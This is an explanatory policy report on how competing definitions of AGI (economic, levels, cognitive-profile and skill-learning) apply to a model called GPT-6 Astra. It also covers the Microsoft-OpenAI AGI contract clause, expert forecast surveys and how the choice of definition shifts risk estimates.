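Testers divide each 10 percent among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, deduction is worth 2 percent, induction 4, understanding other people's mental states 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. GPT-5 got half marks on induction, none on adaptation and full marks on the rest. Adaptation means working out an unstated sorting rule when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong." Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than provide a fixed question set, and they let anyone assess a model by hand with the best tests available.

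The effect of a single gap is easy to work out. A typical question on long-term memory storage asks for a summary of the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on that ability, so its total is the sum of the other nine:

9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57

Full marks for memory storage would have raised the score to 67 percent. A hypothetical model with full marks on everything except memory storage, and zero there, would earn 10 points in each of the other nine areas, for a total of 90 percent. Only 100 percent counts as AGI, and proving new theorems wouldn't raise the model's score because mathematics contributes at most 10 points.

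*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that simple averaging lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, and recalculates the two profiles with a method that penalizes unevenness. With a geometric mean, for example, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, any zero makes the overall score zero, so the imaginary model would drop from 90 percent to 0. The choice of average changes how close to AGI a model appears but not which models pass, because a perfect score requires full marks on all ten abilities under either method.

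The equal weights are harder to defend. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, though few employers would value them equally. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory without AI in mind, but that somebody had to choose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as a pass. It also finds it unclear whether a model has to act on its own or can pass by answering prompts, a distinction that would be decisive under OpenAI's charter.

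Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI." A model could score 100 percent without a tax lawyer's specialist knowledge, because most well-educated adults don't have it either. They also say the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

The profile would be a useful way to judge Astra, but nobody has published a score for it. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used those scores in November. Astra would almost certainly beat 57 percent, given its advances in reasoning, but its memory storage would be hard to score. OpenAI says that Astra can keep notes during long coding sessions and search earlier parts of those sessions, but it is unclear whether this counts as long-term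 memory. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability and are wary of systems that compensate for lacking it, so a strict tester might give no credit for the notes.

### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data. A chess engine that has played millions of games against itself plays better than a person who learned the rules this morning, but the person learned much more per game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, uses this idea in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* to define AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, with no more experience than a person would need.

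ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and people solved all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A system that gets through a level by trying everything will use far more actions than the baseline and look inefficient.

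In May 2026 the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Four months later Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9 percent with another.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, and its best with the adapter cost about $19,000. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the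 same two changes tripled its scores with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the setup. That is too harsh, since the adapter gives no hints about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI's comparison with other models deserves more criticism. Its launch table puts 99.9 percent for Astra next to 7.8 percent for Sol, but only Astra's score comes from the more generous setup. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a very large gap.

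With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games. But it counts only actions. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, so a measure based on cost could give a quite different result.

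A system can easily fail a definition that includes the words "any skill", but passing it is practically impossible because no finite set of games covers every skill a person can learn. These games also have more fixed goals and rules than most jobs do. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and when a model closes one gap, the designers look for another. This approach is reasonable for research but would be awkward in a statute, because a developer could not know in advance which test would be the last.

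### The four definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

The verdicts below are inferences from published results, not official ratings of Astra. The last column gives any published position on the question.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Evidence | Published position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | No | Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra also missed the employee standard | EconoTimes treats the question as open |
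| Levels, at "Emerging AGI" | Yes | Astra is far stronger than the 2023 ChatGPT, which was already at this level | None for Astra |
| Levels, at "Competent AGI" | Undetermined | There is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare Astra with skilled adults | None for Astra |
| Cognitive profile | Undetermined | The only scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None for Astra; *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the systems tested in 2025 fail |
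| Skill-learning efficiency | No | Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness | ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI" |

The "no" under the skill-learning definition depends on ARC Prize's remark that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. People can solve all the games, but Astra got less than two thirds of the available score with that harness. For anyone who thinks the adapter is the fairer setup, the answer would be "undetermined", because Astra would have passed the only available test but most human skills would still be untested.

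The verdict under the economic definition is more secure for now but could change quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in under a year, and another sixfold rise would take it above 90 percent. Even then, someone would have to decide whether freelance projects fairly represent economically valuable work.

These differences would change which systems a statute covers. A law that applied from the Emerging level up would have covered ChatGPT in 2023. A law that used the definition in OpenAI's charter would probably not cover Astra, a model whose cybersecurity capability OpenAI rates as "critical" because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

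### Who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the most prominent claim of AGI when he briefed reporters on Astra on September 3. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this model marked the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." He closed the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

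In Forlini's fuller account of the same briefing, Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. He said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," and that it would also be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. He linked the new era to the model's ability to use a computer as a person does, filling in forms, working through spreadsheets and moving around websites.

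Brockman did not apply his company's charter, at least in the remarks that Fried and Forlini report. Computer use is somewhat relevant to the charter's definition because so much office work happens on a screen, but a system that can operate a spreadsheet does not necessarily outperform an accountant. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the company was not calling Astra AGI, even though Brockman thought "we're there." His claim was therefore a personal judgment by a senior executive with a product to launch, and he put it more cautiously than his closing line suggests.

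Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious. He posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, and didn't define the term. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." Huang had a commercial interest in the claim, because Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run models like Astra.

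Forrester, a consulting firm, agreed with Huang's conclusion but, unlike him, stated its criteria, which it had published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It expects AGI to arrive in four stages and judges that Astra has reached the first, "competent." Setting the criteria a year in advance is a merit, but the first stage is undemanding, since a system only has to work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. That is hard to reconcile with the word "general" or with the autonomy in Forrester's own definition. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends, which is close to the weakness for which GPT-5 lost ten points on the cognitive profile.

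Marcus co-wrote the cognitive profile but did not use it when he denied that Astra was AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says that success on ARC-AGI does not prove AGI. He suggests trying Astra on ten tasks from a bet he made in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. As far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of them. Forrester complains, with some justification, that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The ten include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. By the standard of the paper Marcus co-wrote, an AI could fail both and still be AGI. Marcus also predicted, independently of the bet, that Astra would have trouble with open-ended work in the real world, and Epoch's October results gave this some support.

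As the table notes, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. Chollet took the result as a sign that AGI was closer, so he evidently did not think it had already arrived. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese report on the launch, says he found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and now expects AGI sooner.

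## Why experts have not agreed on a definition

The Roadmap asked committees to define AGI with expert help, on the assumption that experts could agree on a definition. By late 2025, experts had published at least four well-known definitions. In September 2026, people looking at the same test results for GPT-6 Astra still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

Experts may disagree because people will always argue about what AGI means, as they do about democracy. Companies may also have contributed, because billions of their dollars have depended on the definition, which gives them a reason to prefer a convenient one. Or the concept may be so poor that researchers should stop using it. All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different advice for Congress.

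### Agreeing on the facts but not on the word

In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy. Two people can agree on every fact about a country, from its voter turnout to who owns its newspapers, and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. One cares most about competitive elections, and the other about whether poor citizens have any influence. Calling a country democratic also praises it, so neither wants to give up the word.

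*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this idea to AGI and finds that "general intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described. The term expresses approval, it has many parts that people can weigh differently, new cases can change its meaning, and rival users know that others use it differently. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all sides look back to a shared example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but three definitions share it only loosely: OpenAI's charter refers to people at work, Hendrycks and colleagues to a well-educated adult, and Chollet to people learning something new.

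The best evidence for this explanation is the dispute over the "sparks" of AGI that Microsoft researchers saw in GPT-4 in 2023. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Much of the argument over Astra followed the same pattern. The paper also cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, but this is weaker evidence because any young science might have many competing definitions.

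Even if AGI is contested in Gallie's sense, the disagreement won't always matter. Almost everyone would call a system AGI if it outperformed people at every job, learned any new skill as fast as they do and scored 100 percent on the cognitive profile. The choice of definition matters for uneven systems, such as one that excels at mathematics but can't remember what happened the day before. The systems companies have built so far are uneven, and Congress would have to write its law while they still are.

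*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also rates how well each definition would let independent evaluators reach a verdict. It gives each one a low, partial or high mark on five questions: whether it has a usable test, demands breadth, takes a clear position on autonomy, specifies the comparison with people, and sets a standard that stays stable over time. OpenAI's charter gets a partial mark on all five. The cognitive profile and Chollet's definition do best, with high marks on the test, breadth and the comparison with people. None gets a high mark on all five. These ratings are one author's judgment, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would give the same marks.

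The best definition also depends on its purpose. A forecaster needs one linked to measurable trends. A law meant to prevent a disaster should apply early, even if that causes some false alarms, but a false alarm under a contract could wrongly cost one side a large sum. The Roadmap called for a single definition to support an estimate of AGI's likelihood, an assessment of its risks and a policy framework. Experts could reasonably have given the senators a different definition for each.

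### Human-level compared with whom

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to test, how to combine the results, or what resources people and AI systems may each use. A claim that a system is AGI must therefore specify a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how performance is scored, and a budget for computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. Without these, Majumdar argues, the claim is undefined rather than false.

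A simple example shows why the distribution matters. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 on drafting documents but 30 on projects that last for weeks, while a typical office worker scores 70 on both. If 80 percent of the test is drafting, the model's average is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82

and it beats the worker. If only 20 percent is drafting, its average is 43 and it loses badly. Neither the model nor the worker has changed. The budget can matter just as much, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, where the higher one came from a setup that preserved more of the model's reasoning.

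A statute that says only "human-level" leaves all four choices to whoever applies it. Congress could make those choices itself or direct an agency to make them.

But a loose comparison is often enough in law. In the US, an invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art." Nobody has measured that person's abilities, and courts decide what such a person would have known from the evidence in each case. They can do this because the invention already exists. A developer needs to know before starting a training run whether the system would count as AGI, so a loose comparison would be a bigger problem in a ban on building AGI than in a law on liability for harm.

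Majumdar's other results apply less well. One is that a tiny change in the distribution of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. If the test is a simple average, this can happen only to a borderline system, because moving 1 percent of the weight from some tasks to others changes an average out of 100 by at most one point. Laws often deal with borderline cases. Changing the tasks themselves can affect the score more, because a model may solve a puzzle and then fail a reworded version of it. Regulators could reduce that problem by using new questions and repeating the test.

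Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. The proof draws on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property. An AGI law could still work, because the law rarely requires such certainty. A driving examiner watches someone drive for perhaps half an hour and issues a license, knowing that some licensed drivers will crash. The theorem would matter more if Congress required developers to prove how a system will behave, as Russell proposed for certain unacceptable behaviors. No general method could do that for every possible system, though a proof about a particular system might still be possible.

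### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to make AGI a binding trigger in a contract. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and until 2026 the partnership's terms depended on whether AGI had been reached.

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
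| 2023, as reported | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors | OpenAI, at least initially | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | Not announced | OpenAI, subject to verification by an expert panel | Exclusive rights, access to research methods, and revenue payments |
| April 2026 | No AGI condition in the announced terms | Nobody | Payments run to a fixed date instead |

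In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the agreement defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter. The two companies had put language from a mission statement into a contract without adding a test for whether AGI had been reached. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Futurism, some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed to it because the company was so far behind in AI.

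The 2023 version did tie AGI to a profit figure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the news site The Information, which reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put the total at about $100 billion. Futurism describes this as a separate category called "sufficient AGI", which suggests that OpenAI might also have been able to declare AGI on other grounds. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

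A profit test is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures earnings rather than ability. An AI that only chose advertisements could pass if it made enough money, while a system that matched scientists in every field could fail if competition kept its price low. The test also depended on what OpenAI's systems *could* earn, so the companies could still have argued about the forecast. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected its first annual profit in 2029. On that schedule, Microsoft had little reason to fear losing its rights soon.

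The October 2025 agreement changed who would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI, but the announcement did not name the panel's members or give criteria for them to use. AGI would also affect the companies' arrangement much less than before (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Verification would also end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft.

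Those payments gave the two companies opposite interests in the panel's verdict. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts them at about 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred to wait for the world economy to grow by 10 percent. Each position suited the speaker's company, though that doesn't prove either man was insincere.

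The 2025 deal left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, compute thresholds would apply to its models. This is especially relevant to legislators because even a contract built around AGI used computing power for a restriction that had to apply before any declaration.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they changed the deal again. Microsoft (2026) announced, without mentioning AGI, that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

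Willison and the consulting firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the clause was dead. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reports that the expert panel is gone too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as uncertain, because the companies have not said publicly whether the panel still has any function. OpenAI never submitted a declaration to the panel.

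When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI's claims about Astra were a formal declaration of AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Brockman could therefore welcome everyone to the AGI era in September 2026 without contractual consequences, whereas six months earlier a formal declaration would have sent the company to an expert panel with a large share of its revenue at stake.

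### What a legislator can learn from the clause

An expert panel takes the decision away from a company with a stake in the outcome, but the experts still need a test for AGI. If Congress created a panel without specifying one, whoever appointed its members would have a great deal of influence over the answer. Chollet and the economists at an AI company, for example, might all be well qualified and still reach different verdicts on the same model.

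The April 2026 terms avoid the problem by using a date and a dollar cap. Congress could similarly make a duty begin on a given date, or when a company reaches a given size. The duty would then lose its direct connection to what the AI can do, and that connection matters more for public safety than for dividing revenue.

Using AGI as a regulatory trigger would also reverse the developer's incentive. Under the contract, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft had strong reason to challenge a premature claim. If a law restricted AGI, a developer would gain by denying that it had built AGI. Its competitors might object, but some would be building similar systems and would want the same lenient reading of the law. A regulator therefore could not wait for a company to declare AGI and would need its own access to the model.

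A mistake in a statute would also be harder to fix than one in a contract. Microsoft and OpenAI were able to rewrite their terms twice in six months because only two parties had to agree. Congress would have to pass a new law, unless it had let an agency update the definition.

The clause does not prove that an AGI trigger can't work. Neither company said it dropped the clause because of the definition, and both had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for instance, wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers. Investors may not have given up on AGI triggers. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cites a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone, though the terms were still under negotiation. Later filings describe a milestone that would require Amazon to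 invest the rest, but GeekWire found that the milestone's definition was redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it is AGI.

Financial interests explain OpenAI's changing tests better than they explain the wider disagreement. ARC Prize is a nonprofit, and the 33 researchers who wrote the cognitive profile had no revenue share that depended on their definition, yet the two groups still disagree about what AGI is.

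### Should policymakers drop the term?

Some researchers think the search for a definition is a mistake. *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that the term makes it harder to choose good goals. One problem it identifies is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word think they want the same thing. Schumer's p(doom) round is a good example of this illusion.

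Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that AGI encourages bad science, because a vague goal makes it hard to design an experiment that could prove a claim wrong. They add that talk of AGI presents choices about values as technical questions. Whether an AI should replace a nurse or help one, for example, depends partly on what kind of health care people want, which an intelligence test can't determine. They want researchers to set specific goals, accept that there are several worth pursuing, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

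Critics of AGI hype add that the term is now more useful for publicity than for science. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it once appeared only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Siegler calls it a marketing term, and Brockman's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept" does little to counter that criticism. A senator who accepted this criticism would ask about particular effects instead, such as how many paralegals an AI system might replace or whether it could break into a power company's network.

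Many bills would be better without the term "AGI," but it is hard to avoid altogether. OpenAI's stated mission is about AGI, and people who want Congress to stop companies from building it need a way to refer to it. Even without consensus, anyone can write a working definition, meaning one that serves a particular purpose and is not meant to capture the term's true meaning.

Catastrophe bonds, for example, let insurers pay outside investors to take on the risk of rare disasters, such as a hurricane hitting Miami. Reuters recounts that opaque early agreements led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over what a bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. The industry then moved toward payout triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a specific location, so nobody had to settle what a catastrophe is. The drawback is that a disaster may not meet the trigger. A slow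 storm could flood a city without reaching the specified wind speed, and the insurer would get nothing from the bond.

Statutes, like these bond contracts, use working definitions. Biologists have long disagreed about what a species is. The Endangered Species Act leaves that question open and, for legal purposes, counts subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates as species. Federal agencies decide which populations are distinct enough. People still sue over individual decisions, but the government has been protecting animals under the Act since 1973.

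Congress could treat AGI the same way. A bill on unemployment could define it by the share of paid work that a system can do, and a bill on loss of control could define it by how long a system can pursue a goal without supervision. Experts would be much more useful to a committee that had already chosen its purpose, because they could then say which test fits and how often it would be wrong. The drafters might also no longer need the word. A law that applied to any system able to work unsupervised for a month would cover the same systems whether or not it called them AGI, and if it left the term out, courts would not have to decide what else it might mean.

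## How the choice of definition changes forecasts and risk estimates

The committees were supposed to define AGI, then assess how likely it was and how large its risks would be. Well before the Roadmap, researchers were already asking AI experts when human-level AI would arrive, and the answers depended heavily on how the question described it.

### Every task or every occupation

The clearest example is an October 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited roughly 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher, the invitation did not mention risk and respondents were paid. Both measures were meant to keep people with strong views on AI risk from dominating the sample.

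Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The researchers told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

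The average forecast gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every task by 2047, and the same chance that it could do every occupation by 2116. The 10 percent dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. The gap also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which put occupations more than sixty years behind tasks.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey in which researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. This 69-year gap is very hard to make sense of. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and talking to relatives, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do all of those. Perhaps a job is more than its tasks, but that hardly explains so long a gap.

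Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Before answering the occupation question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would be able to do. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that the word "occupation" may have made people think of physical work or, despite the instructions, of employers actually adopting the machines.

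The format of the question changed the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. People who named the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away.

A senator could therefore have quoted the same survey for a date in the 2040s or one in the next century. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that reports of the survey used the task figure, which gives the earlier date, far more often than the occupation figure. Adamczewski's own analysis combines the two questions, uses the median instead of the mean, and arrives at 2073. That is a fairer summary than the task figure of 2047 alone, but it's unclear what event the date refers to. It also hides wide disagreement. A quarter of the experts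 put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

### Newer forecasts

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The closest recent equivalent comes from a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

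For this panel, AGI meant an AI system on the market that could beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. (A footnote in the same post describes the bar as "the top human performance," which is higher.)

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050. It would be easy to misread this as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two figures gives

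0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about 40 percent, although multiplying medians is only a rough method.

The panel's AGI is in several ways an easier target than machines that can do every task. It needs no robots, can fall short on a tenth of the tasks, and can cost more than a worker. Yet the panel's experts gave a slightly later date, even though they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The requirement to beat 90th-percentile professionals and the choice of experts may each explain some of this. The condition that most panelists agree also makes the question partly a forecast of other forecasters' opinions. The institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first post about the panel, after readers found an error in how it had presented a question of that kind.

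Other groups expect AGI much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. That is a demanding definition of AGI, but anyone can take the survey online, so it probably attracts people who follow AI closely.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes a similar shift on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The site's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The review points out that a forecasting site needs checkable criteria. This makes the definition of AGI narrower and easier to meet, so the site's dates are probably too early.

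| Forecast | What the AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks (2023) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations (2023) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | Nearly all non-physical work, better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
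| AI Futures Project (2025 forecasters) | Every cognitive task, better than people | 2030 |
| Metaculus (early 2026) | The site's own checkable criteria | About 2033 |

Definitions can't explain all of these differences, because the forecasters and survey dates also differ. Sarma and colleagues conclude that a lot of disagreement would remain even if everyone used one definition, since people in the same organization with the same data often reach very different dates. Track records don't yet show whose dates are more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that forecasters who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted a year of AI progress about as well as those who expected it later.

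### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to people using "AGI" for different events. First, an AI system gains the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Then businesses deploy it in products and everyday work. Last, it transforms society enough to show up in productivity figures, the labor market or the balance of power between countries. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

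The gaps between these events could be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

Different policies should therefore respond to different events. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should respond to capability, because a dangerous system can cause harm before it is widely used. Labor and education policy can wait for economic data.

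The review also contains a slip that shows how easily definitions get mixed up. When reporting the 69-year gap, Sarma and colleagues replace the wording about every task with a phrase from an older survey, about AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person. With that wording the gap looks quite reasonable, since automating the last few professions might well take decades longer than automating most of them. A reader would never guess that the actual questions were nearly the same. (Language models wrote most of the review's prose, and RAND's researchers checked it.)

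### How the definition changes the risk estimate

The effect on probability and risk is easiest to see with invented numbers. A forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, AI will be able to do nearly all desk work as well as professionals. If that happens, the forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that robots will be able to do nearly all physical work by then too. If AGI only has to do desk work, the probability of AGI by 2030 is 60 percent. If it has to do physical work as well, the probability is

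0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

or 12 percent. The forecaster's expectations about the technology are the same in both cases.

Now add the forecaster's view, also invented, of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over the following ten years.

| What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of work | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
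| Desk work only | 48% | 1% | 0.48% |
| Desk work and physical work | 12% | 4% | 0.48% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **1.00%** |

With the desk-work definition, AGI accounts for 0.96 percentage points of the 1 percent total chance of catastrophe. With the stricter definition, it accounts for only 0.48 points, because a world in which AI does desk work but not physical work no longer counts as having AGI, though that world is just as dangerous as before. A committee that chose the stricter definition and asked only about the risks of AGI would miss more than half of the total risk. It would also conclude that AGI is more dangerous, because the chance of catastrophe given AGI rises from 1.6 to 4 percent.

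A better method is to describe what the AI can do, without using the label. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that the panel made this way in May and June, on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks. Senators could use both estimates without deciding which scenario counts as AGI.

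In the 2023 survey, the wording of the questions affected researchers' risk estimates less than their forecast dates. AI Impacts asked about the risk of human extinction or a similar outcome in four ways, and the median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. The estimates may be robust, or 5 percent may be what many people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

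### Danger before AGI

Sarma and colleagues write that "dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition," and give hacking, biological research and persuasion as examples. Bengio told the senators much the same thing in 2023. GPT-6 Astra is now a real case, since it has a critical cybersecurity rating but probably doesn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

The claim that these dangers would come before AGI "under any definition" is too broad. Google DeepMind's scale classes the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", so by that definition AGI came first. The claim is right for more demanding definitions, under which a law triggered by AGI would also take the longest to apply.

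AGI could also arrive without some of the dangers people associate with it. Sarma and colleagues note that a system might meet an economic definition but not pursue goals on its own, which is the trait behind many fears about losing control of AI. A law using such a definition would then apply too late to address hacking and earlier than needed to address loss of control.

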